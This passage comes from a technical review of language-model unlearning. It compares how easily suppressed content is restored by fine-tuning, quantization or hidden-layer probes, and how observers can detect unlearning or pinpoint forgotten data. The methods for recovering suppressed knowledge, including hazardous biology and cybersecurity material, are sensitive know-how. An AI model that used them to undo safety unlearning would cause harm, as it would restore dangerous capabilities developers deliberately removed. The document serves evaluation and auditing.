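margin ≥ log( p / (1 − p) ).

For p = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.94, so a retrained model with a margin of −4.01 would be at least 1.07 lower. The theorem assumes that, wherever training settles, the retain loss keeps the average of log(p/(1 − p)) above some floor. The cliff follows if this floor is higher than the retrained model's margin.

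The proof depends almost entirely on the assumed floor. It never uses saturation, which is only a reason to expect a floor. In 34 of the 42 cases, the measured average was above the retrained model's margin, which establishes the cliff in those cases without assuming a floor. But the researchers had already measured the margins directly, and this check doesn't show why training stopped where it did.

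### Margin Calibration

The proposed remedy, Margin Calibration, is a short extra phase of training for a model that has already been through another unlearning method. Its loss is

original unlearning loss + margin hinge + 0.05 · KL term.

The hinge is the margin penalty described earlier. It pushes strongly on a token until the token's margin nears the retrained model's. The KL term keeps the model close to the retrained model on ordinary instructions that are in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

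With the same settings for all 14 methods, the average ROUGE-L after restoration fell from 0.41 to 0.18 at the smallest size, and every method improved. The main drawback was lower utility, which affected 13 of the 14. Measured with a single evaluation program, utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The paper's main table shows a drop from 0.44 to 0.11, but those two figures come from different programs.

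### Methods in the same band that don't saturate

If saturation caused the cliff, methods that don't saturate should suppress content more deeply. The paper classifies four of the 14 methods as non-saturating: GradDiff, RMU, UNDIAL and PDU (which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem). The table gives results for these four methods and three saturating ones at the smallest size. The last two columns show the ROUGE-L score after restoration, without and with Margin Calibration.

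| Method | Push fades? | Margin | Restored text | Restored text with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | yes | −2.03 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | yes | −0.59 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| JensUn | yes | −0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | no | −2.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| RMU | no | −1.22 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| PDU | no | −1.12 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| UNDIAL | no | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

All seven margins are well above the retrained model's −4.01. Before calibration, the four non-saturating methods averaged 0.43 on restored text and the ten saturating methods averaged 0.41, so a push that doesn't fade gave no protection. A separate reason for UNDIAL to stop early is that its training target leaves the unwanted token some probability. For the other three, the paper assumes the floor. A strong enough retain loss can keep a token's probability up despite a constant push, so the retain loss may explain the cliff better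 than saturation.

One variant of Margin Calibration is meant for developers who have no retrained model, so it takes its target margins from the model before unlearning. The unlearned model is already below those high margins, so the hinge on the forgotten answers is almost inactive. Most of the downward pressure comes from the original unlearning loss, while a second hinge protects the retained answers. For the ten saturating methods, the average on restored text still fell from 0.41 to 0.24, compared with 0.19 under the standard version. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an active hinge on the forgotten answers. This is some evidence against the claim that more training on a saturating loss can't help, although average utility also fell further, to 0.07.

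The best evidence for a constant push comes from GradDiff. When the researchers removed its gradient-ascent term during calibration and kept the hinge, restored text rose from 0.16 to 0.30, so the constant push evidently helped limit restoration. But it wasn't enough by itself, since GradDiff without calibration scored 0.43.

The cliff is also less clear outside TOFU. On MUSE's news articles, 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin. Further training restored almost nothing there even without calibration, raising average ROUGE-L only from 0.047 to 0.053.

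### Overshooting the retrained model

The hinge never pushes a margin back up, so calibration can lower margins too far. At the smallest size, the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, which made the correct token about 24 trillion times less likely, relative to its strongest competitor, than in the retrained model. The gap was 0.9 to 15 for NPO and its seven variants, and more than 90 for GradDiff and PDU. UNDIAL's margin never fell below the retrained model's.

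Ending further below the retrained model seems to have helped little. CRNPO ended only 0.9 below it and scored 0.21 on restored text, while PDU ended 96 below and scored 0.15. CRNPO and RSNPO, another NPO variant that stopped close to the target, were also the only two models to pass TOFU's forget-quality threshold, but their utility was only 0.04 and 0.07.

The margin also can't fully explain why the calibrated models resisted restoration. During the extra training, it rose by 7.2 for the NPO model and by 102 for the GradDiff model. Calibration had put these models 4.0 and 91 below the retrained model, so both probably ended above it again, though the comparison is approximate because the rises come from a smaller sample of questions. Yet restored text stayed at 0.25 for NPO and 0.16 for GradDiff.

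Some of the resistance to restoration may reflect damage to the model, since a model that can't write sentences will score low whatever it still knows. When asked for the name of an author born in Taipei, the calibrated GradDiff model produced a string of question marks and apostrophes. After further training it wrote fluently again, but replied that the name "is not provided". The calibrated RMU model had a utility of zero and scored 0.03 on restored text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The general abilities of the models that resisted restoration had often collapsed, while the RMU model, which had been changed more selectively, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

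Collapse doesn't fully explain the drop in restored text. At three billion parameters, calibration lowered restored text from 0.43 to 0.15 on average, while 11 of the 14 models stayed within 0.02 of their earlier MMLU accuracy. These models had kept much of their general knowledge, although a multiple-choice test can miss damage to writing.

Stopping calibration sooner doesn't solve the utility problem either. GradDiff's utility was zero in every run that used fewer steps or a rule that halted calibration at a chosen margin. Raising the weight of the KL term from 0.05 to 0.2 doubled GradDiff's utility to 0.22 and reduced restored text to 0.05. But the same change made content suppressed with SimNPO much easier to restore, so no single weight suited every method.

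Overshoot also leaves a trace that outsiders could look for. A membership score estimates whether a model was trained on a given text, and its accuracy is reported as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration lowered the average AUC of a score based on prediction loss from 0.85 to 0.17. But an AUC of 0.17 is as informative as 0.83, because an outsider can treat an unusually high loss as the sign of a forgotten text. Across five such scores, the average distance from chance barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32, and it improved for only 6 of the 14 methods.

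### Reversibility and the size of the change

Work presented at ICML in 2026 suggests that how easily suppressed content is restored depends more on how far training moves the weights than on the shape of the loss. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief further training restores nearly the original performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too. They applied 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and computer code, to the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. The table gives its accuracy in percent after unlearning and after further training. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

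| Loss and step size | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained briefly | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| NPO, small | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent, large | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO, large | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

With small steps, gradient ascent appeared to have destroyed the model, but brief training restored almost everything. With steps six times as large, the model permanently lost the material it was meant to forget, along with everything else. NPO's results were less extreme in both cases. A non-saturating objective can therefore make forgetting hard to reverse, but here it did so only by ruining the model.

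Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a change to each layer's weights. When the changes are small, their effects roughly add up, and a shift near the output can badly degrade the answers while leaving the earlier layers' representations mostly intact. When the changes are large and spread over many layers, their effects compound. The researchers tested this by measuring how far the average internal activations had moved from the original model's. With small steps under gradient ascent, the distance on the forget set was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after further training. With large steps, it was 133 after unlearning and stayed above 100 after further training.

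The extra training used the forget set itself, so some of the restored accuracy could be new learning. Comparison with a model retrained without the forget set makes this easier to judge, because that model has to learn the material from scratch. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly regained the forgotten text, and the retrained model resisted relearning best. The unlearned models evidently retained some trace of the text, whether or not their loss had saturated. In *BLADE*'s tests, further training also undid part of the forgetting, both for its own method, whose push stops at a threshold, and for PDU, whose push doesn't fade.

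### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes less memory. A common four-bit scheme divides the largest weight in a group by seven and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of the result. If the largest weight is 0.7, the multiples are 0.1 apart. If unlearning had moved another weight in the group from 0.32 to 0.28, quantization would erase the change, because both values round to 0.3.

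Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured the effect on MUSE's news articles. The table shows scores for knowledge of the forgotten and retained articles.

| Model | Forgotten, full precision | Forgotten, four bits | Retained, full precision | Retained, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
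| Retrained | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO with a KL term | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

Rounding brought both models trained with a KL term almost back to the level of the rounded original. It also restored knowledge that the models were meant to keep but that unlearning had damaged, so it seems to have undone the unlearning as a whole. The gradient ascent model recovered slightly more than the NPO model, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument against saturating losses. Without a KL term, only the NPO model recovered anything. That fits the idea that a weakening gradient keeps a model closer to its starting point, but NPO preserved the knowledge it was meant to remove as well as the useful knowledge.

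Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to sharp minima, meaning that the model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values and rounding moves it outside that range. In a plot of one unlearned model, the forget loss changed more steeply around the final weights than the retain loss. During training, their remedy simulates rounding on a small share of sensitive weights, typically about 0.1 percent, and updates only the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for retaining. For gradient ascent with a KL term, this lowered the rounded model's score on forgotten articles from 50.9 to 33.0, below the rounded retrained model's 36.0, but its score on retained knowledge also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. For NPO with a KL term, the retained knowledge score fell further, from 48.8 to 31.6. The remedy made forgetting more durable for both losses but did not change whether either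 one saturates.

### More selective updates

If lasting forgetting requires large changes, a developer can try to make them only where they do no harm. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) update a weight only when the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign, so that each update helps the model both forget the unwanted content and do well on retained text. The signs agree for about half of the weights.

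The method also computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that has relearned the unwanted material, because the researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant parts of the network dormant, after which the gradient can no longer be used to find them. It rescales this gradient to a constant size because they saw it shrink late in training. In a test on forgetting Python code with a very small model, the loss on the code after restoration was 8.51 with rescaling and 4.80 without it, where a higher loss means more lasting forgetting.

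The rescaling result is some of the best evidence for keeping the gradient from shrinking during training. The researchers rejected any run that raised the loss on retained text by more than 0.05, so collapse can't easily explain the result. The result also shows that the gradient can shrink for reasons other than the loss function. In these tests, rescaling worked best with gradient ascent, whose gradient on the logits doesn't fade, but the gradient on the weights can still shrink when the neurons involved switch off. But rescaling didn't help in every setup, and the sign rule accounted for most of the improvement over TAR, an earlier method designed to resist restoration.

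Xu and colleagues likewise got their most promising result with a selective method, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss and changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 percent. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent. The test was also fairly easy, because the extra training included nothing from the forget set, and in their main experiments training on a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

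Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge, and a habit such as flattery may respond differently. Sondej and colleagues used questions and answers about animal abuse to try to remove a tendency toward cruelty, with partial success. The sign rule helped somewhat, but computing gradients on a relearned copy didn't help. They suggest that cruelty may be a shallower feature of the model than the skills and facts in their other tests.

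## Detecting that a model was trained to suppress something

Someone who wants to restore suppressed content first has to know that a developer suppressed something. An observer may be able to tell that a model was altered without learning what was suppressed, or may be able to identify the suppressed text itself. Overshoot makes both easier, because a probability far below what a model never trained on the text would assign is as revealing as one that is too high. The few available comparisons don't establish that suppression with saturating losses is harder to detect, though one might expect it to be because these losses push less as suppression proceeds.

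### Losses that are too high

Suppose a developer makes a model forget a passage. An observer trains several similar models without the passage and finds that their per-token losses on it all lie between 1.6 and 2.4.

| Model | Loss per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Retrained without the passage | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Over-suppressed | 6.0 | 0.002 |

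The original model's loss is too low for a model that never saw the passage, and the over-suppressed model's is too high. A test for low losses alone would miss the over-suppressed model. A test that measures the distance from 2.0 in either direction would detect both models, the over-suppressed one more easily because its loss is 4.0 away and the original's is only 1.5 away.

Here an observer can tell from the high loss both that the model was altered and which passage it was trained to suppress. In extreme cases, the observer doesn't need comparison models. A model that guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of log 32,000, or about 10.4. Ordinary training should not leave a model with a higher loss than that on fluent prose, so a loss of 15 would suggest deliberate suppression.

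A suppressed habit can leave a similar trace in plain text. Suppose comparable models use the word "goblin" in 30 percent of their answers about folklore, and the model under test never uses it in 20 such answers. The chance of that by luck is about 0.0008, so an observer has good reason to think someone trained the model to avoid the word. An observer who searched thousands of words would need stronger evidence, because a few would be missing by luck.

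An unlearned model can match the baseline's average loss and still be detected. In the earlier Harry Potter example, a retrained model had a loss of 0.5 on an ordinary sentence and 3 on a sentence full of invented names. An unlearned model with a loss of 1.75 on both has the same average, so a test that applies one threshold to all text may not detect it. An observer who knows the baseline for each sentence will see that 1.75 is too high for the ordinary sentence and too low for the one with invented names.

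*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an observer receives a model and an example, and has to say whether the developer unlearned the example or never trained on it. If unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained without the example, the observer can only guess. Tests with a separate decision rule for each example did much better than tests with one rule for all examples, on both an image classifier and the language model PaLM 2. Earlier studies had mostly used a single rule and therefore overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides. Hayes and colleagues also found that a simple attempt to choose a separate point to stop unlearning for each example didn't improve privacy.

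### Traces on unrelated questions

An observer who doesn't know what the developer suppressed can't look up the right passage. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested whether unlearning can still be detected with questions about other subjects. The researchers used NPO or representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark from four language models. They then trained a small classifier to tell an original model from its unlearned version.

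RMU, the other method, acts on a model's internal activations. Its forget loss is the average over the forget set of

‖M(x) − c·v‖²,

where M(x) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. A second term protects performance on the retain set. If the activation is (1, 2) and the target c·v is (4, 6), the distance is 5 and the loss is 25. Halfway to the target, the loss is 6.25 and the gradient is half as large. The push fades as the activation approaches its target, but not because any particular token has become rare, and *Crossing the Margin Cliff* counts RMU as non-saturating. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show theoretically that this steering makes the model less confident in its tokens.

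The classifier used either the text of the model's answers, which an encoder turned into vectors, or the activations just before the model computes its logits. Chen and colleagues report over 90 percent accuracy even on unrelated prompts, but accuracy depends on the unlearning method and the classifier's input. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, gives 99 to 100 percent for text from Zephyr-7B after NPO, whatever the subject of the questions. For RMU, accuracy on unrelated prompts was generally above 90 percent with activations, but sometimes little better than chance with text alone. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists benchmark results for text answers to MMLU questions.

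| Model after RMU | Detection accuracy from text |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

The largest model was the easiest to detect, and Chen and colleagues conclude that detectability increases with size. They may be right, but they tested only four models, each from a different family, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the eight-billion-parameter one. RMU may also have changed some of the models more than others.

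Combining many answers can strengthen a weak signal. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 answers would be correct more than 99 percent of the time at Llama's accuracy. At Zephyr's accuracy of 53.7 percent, it would take about 500 answers to reach 95 percent, assuming the classifier is really better than chance. The errors are probably correlated, so more answers would help less than this.

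The classifier also had to be trained on a mix of answers, half to hazardous questions and half to MMLU questions. For Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, training only on answers to hazardous questions lowered the classifier's accuracy on MMLU answers from 79 to 52 percent, according to Papernotes. The classifier had apparently learned how the model behaves on the forgotten subject, which didn't help it classify answers on other subjects.

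Collecting those examples requires both an original model and an unlearned one. An observer without the original could train the classifier on other models instead. The study's poster, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues), reports that a classifier trained on the activations of one RMU model is highly accurate on another, but according to Papernotes, classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly.

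### Where NPO and RMU leave their marks

To see what the classifier might be detecting, Chen and colleagues compared the two versions of each model along the directions in which their activations varied most. In Yi-34B, NPO visibly shifted the activations in the final layer, even on unrelated questions. RMU produced a similar shift in layer 13, near the weights it had changed, but not in the final layer. That fits the difference in the text results, because a change confined to the middle of the network need not affect the wording of an ordinary answer.

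NPO's clear trace may come from general damage to the model rather than from suppression. Papernotes attributes it to NPO making the model worse even on unrelated tasks, and Gu and colleagues found severe damage from NPO on the same benchmark. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, also reports incoherent text from an NPO version of Llama-3-8B. A classifier can easily tell incoherent answers from fluent ones without recognizing suppression, and a model damaged by careless fine-tuning on something else might look the same to it. Testing the classifier on such models would show whether it can tell the difference.

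The study also looked at whether an observer could identify the forgotten material. According to Papernotes, statistics such as the entropy of the model's predictions distinguished forgotten data from other data with more than 70 percent accuracy. The best results for detecting whether unlearning had taken place were much higher.

### Finding the forgotten question

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (*FUMA*; Mou, Deepak and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested whether an observer can single out one question that a model was trained to forget. Its best-known result, 99 percent accuracy, required access to the model's weights.

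The experiments used 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B. Most had forgotten a single question-answer pair, about either a fictitious author from TOFU or a real public figure. The observer receives a list of questions without the answers, and the developer targeted exactly one of them. Because the observer already knows that the developer suppressed something, the experiments measure only how well the observer can find what it was.

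The table shows how often the observer's first choice was correct with five candidates drawn from all topics.

| Evidence | Access needed | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | none | 20% |
| GPT-4's reading of the answers | text | 23% |
| Loss on each question | token probabilities | 20% |
| Change in loss since before unlearning | probabilities from both versions | 49% |
| Size of the gradient | weights | 41% |
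| Gradient in the adapter relative to other layers | weights, with a separate adapter | 99% |

The adapter in the last row is a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the network. Mou and colleagues trained only these matrices, not the original weights. For each candidate question, the observer computes the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss and divides its size in the adapter by its size in the rest of the network. The forgotten question almost always has the highest ratio. Even with 1,000 candidates, this method found the right question 98 percent of the time, while a method based on loss never did.

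The observer doesn't need a short list. In tests on 30 models trained to forget a fact about a public figure, the observer first ranked the people, then ranked all the questions about the top three. This method found the right question among 2,878 in 90 percent of cases.

A model's loss on a question doesn't reliably show whether that question was unlearned, because some questions are harder to predict than others. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on one question from 1.0 to 1.8, while an unrelated question has a loss of 2.5 throughout. An observer who sees only the final losses will pick the unrelated question. Comparing them with the losses before unlearning shows that only the first question's loss rose, by 0.8.

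The 99 percent figure also depends on the adapter being separate from the other weights. If a developer merges them before releasing the model, the observer can't compute this ratio directly. An attack that used only the gradient in the layers outside the adapter found the forgotten question in 33 percent of cases, which is better than guessing. Mou and colleagues expect the attack to generalize to models without adapters but leave testing this to later work.

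More unlearning made the forgotten question stand out more. The gap between its gradient score and the next-highest score grew more than sixfold as training continued for up to 1,000 passes. The gap was also about twenty times as large when the model forgot 20 questions on a topic as when it forgot one. This supports the idea that continued pressure leaves a clearer trace. But all these experiments used GradDiff, which doesn't saturate, so they can't show whether a saturating loss would leave a fainter trace.

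There is also reason to doubt that saturation would defeat this attack, because the observer computes the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss. That gradient has a magnitude close to 1 with respect to an improbable token's logit. A saturating training loss has a small gradient on such a token, but that doesn't shrink the observer's gradient, which depends on the trained model and not on the loss used to train it.

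### Observers who have the earlier version

Even if a model matches its baseline perfectly, someone who saw the earlier version can still tell what it forgot. The table extends the first example to four passages.

| Passage | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten by retraining | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Forgotten with overshoot | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Retained | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never in the training data | 2.0 | 2.0 |

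After retraining, the forgotten passage looks exactly like one that was never in the data. Comparing the model before and after retraining still reveals the suppression, because the loss on the passage rises from 0.5 to 2.0. Overshoot only makes this rise larger, so avoiding overshoot offers limited protection against the comparison.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen using a model's predictions before and after unlearning. It worked even with exact unlearning, which retrains every part of a model that used the deleted data. On one set of images, it scored 95.6 percent overall. Most of their tests used image classifiers, but they also tested a language model. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that queries a language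 model before and after unlearning to infer whether a text was unlearned. A second attack in that paper reconstructs the text itself, given access to the weights.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts a model's original weights from the altered ones and finds the directions in which they differ most. If the model's activations line up with one of these directions while it reads a question, the question probably concerns something the training changed. This method detected questions on erased topics with up to 95.42 percent accuracy, and pushing the activations along these directions could recover some of the erased information. Anyone can make this comparison if the developer publishes the weights of both versions.

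Training a model to forget can also affect texts outside the forget set. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the change in loss to check whether forgetting one group of claims also affected related claims that the training did not target. If related claims were affected, an observer might learn the subject of the forget set but be unable to identify its exact contents.

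Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for their data to be removed. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading methods made over half of the remaining training examples easier to identify as training data. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that privacy got worse for many retained examples. Fu and colleagues found that retraining an image classifier without the forget set raised the share of retained images that an attack recognized as training data from 80 to 91 percent. That increase alone doesn't prove a loss of privacy, because the attack may have labeled more images as training data whether or not they were. But their own attack, which uses both the original and retrained classifiers, identified retained data more accurately than attacks on either one alone.

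Detecting suppression is harder with only the final model. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli describe a benchmark for determining whether a language model retained, forgot or never learned a fact. They point out that existing tests often need expensive retrained models for comparison and are unreliable on single examples.

### Knowledge left in the hidden layers

A model may also have information in its activations that it no longer gives in its answers. A model never trained on that information would lack it in both places, so this mismatch is a sign of suppression.

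*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows mathematically how such a mismatch can arise. If moving the activations in some direction raises every logit by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the probabilities stay the same. The activations can then carry any amount of information along that direction without affecting the output. Because the proof shows only that this is possible, the paper also reports a search for hidden information in real models.

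Researchers attached a new output layer, called a probe, to each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each probe to write the answers to 80 percent of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. When asked the year of a stag party described in a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe a few layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005. On TOFU, news articles and hazardous biology, probes usually recovered more information than the models' own answers revealed. RMU had appeared robust in earlier tests with simpler probes and multiple-choice questions, but probes that could write free-form answers recovered a considerable amount of information from models unlearned with it.

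The probe is trained on most of the forget set, so some of its success may come from learning what a typical answer looks like. Training the same probe on a model retrained without the forget set would show how much of its success does, but the comparison includes only the original and unlearned models. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with linear probes, which recovered nearly the original accuracy from the hidden layers of unlearned models.

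### Are saturating losses harder to detect?

Saturating losses are expected to overshoot less, but NPO can still miss the baseline because its weight depends only on a text's starting probability and how far training has moved it. If the two Harry Potter sentences are equally long and start with the same loss, the weight fades equally on both, even though their baselines differ. NPO can therefore leave the ordinary sentence too unlikely and the one with invented names too likely. An observer with the right comparison could detect either error.

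The comparison between NPO and RMU goes against the claim that training with a saturating objective is harder to detect. NPO saturates, yet it was much easier to detect than RMU from the text a small model generated. But the two methods differ in far more than saturation. NPO acts on the probabilities of answers and RMU acts on activations, and NPO may have been easier to detect because it damaged the model more.

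Reisizadeh and colleagues make a wider comparison on TOFU, using a membership score based on a text's least probable tokens. A lower score means the model shows less sign of having trained on the text. Their method, PARS, combines NPO with a term that makes the forgotten answers harder to extract with probes.

| Method | Does the push on a rare token fade? | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | −1.8 |
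| RMU | no | −3.1 |
| NPO | yes | −3.6 |
| SimNPO | yes | −5.4 |
| GradDiff | no | −6.3 |
| PARS | only in its NPO term | −104.6 |

GradDiff moved the score further than NPO did, as the argument predicts, but RMU moved it least. The paper treats lower scores as better and gives no score for a retrained model. If a retrained model scored −3.6, this measure could not distinguish the NPO model from it. If it scored −6, the measure would still detect signs of the training data in the NPO model but would barely distinguish the GradDiff model from the retrained one.

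PARS is the clearest candidate for overshoot. Its score of −104.6 is more than 16 times as far below zero as any other method's, and a retrained model seems unlikely to get a similar score. The extra term resembles gradient ascent because it raises the probes' prediction loss. Retraining the probes as the model changes should limit this increase, but the score suggests that the loss still rose a lot. An observer could probably use the score as evidence of unlearning, even though the paper reports it as a success.

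The Margin Calibration result is a similar reason for caution, because the method moved membership scores from one side of chance to the other. Neither result isolates the effect of saturation. The experiment proposed earlier for anti-behaviors could also test this effect, since it varies only how soon the push fades. The researchers would need to compare models of equal general ability, so that the classifier couldn't rely on signs of damage, and measure each model's distance from a retrained model in both directions.

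### Auditors, data subjects and attackers

Detection can be welcome when an auditor does it, for example to check that a developer removed someone's data, or to find out whether a model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge still holds that knowledge in its hidden layers. A clear trace helps the auditor by showing that something changed, but it doesn't show that the developer removed the right thing. The NPO models that could be detected from every answer may have left such a clear trace because they worked badly.

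The same trace is a risk to people whose data a developer removed. Identifying the forgotten text reveals that the model was once trained on it, and possibly that someone asked for its removal. Matching the baseline protects these people from observers who see only the final model, but not from anyone who kept a copy of the earlier model or saved its predictions on the text.

An attacker who knows that a model has unlearned something can concentrate on restoring it. *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a set of slides by Liu, who co-wrote the ICLR study, states that one can easily infer what a model unlearned from its remaining behavior. That seems too strong for an attacker who sees only text. GPT-4 picked the forgotten question from five candidates barely more often than chance, and the RMU version of Zephyr-7B was almost indistinguishable from the original on unrelated questions.

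Fu and colleagues tested three defenses against their attack: returning only the predicted label, which hides the probabilities; differential privacy, which adds noise during training; and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. All three made the attack less accurate, but they also reduced the model's own accuracy. Dropout gave the best balance between the two. Mou and colleagues suggest training models on plausible alternative answers, so that they become uncertain about the forgotten fact instead of avoiding it, which is closer to how a model that was never trained on the fact behaves.
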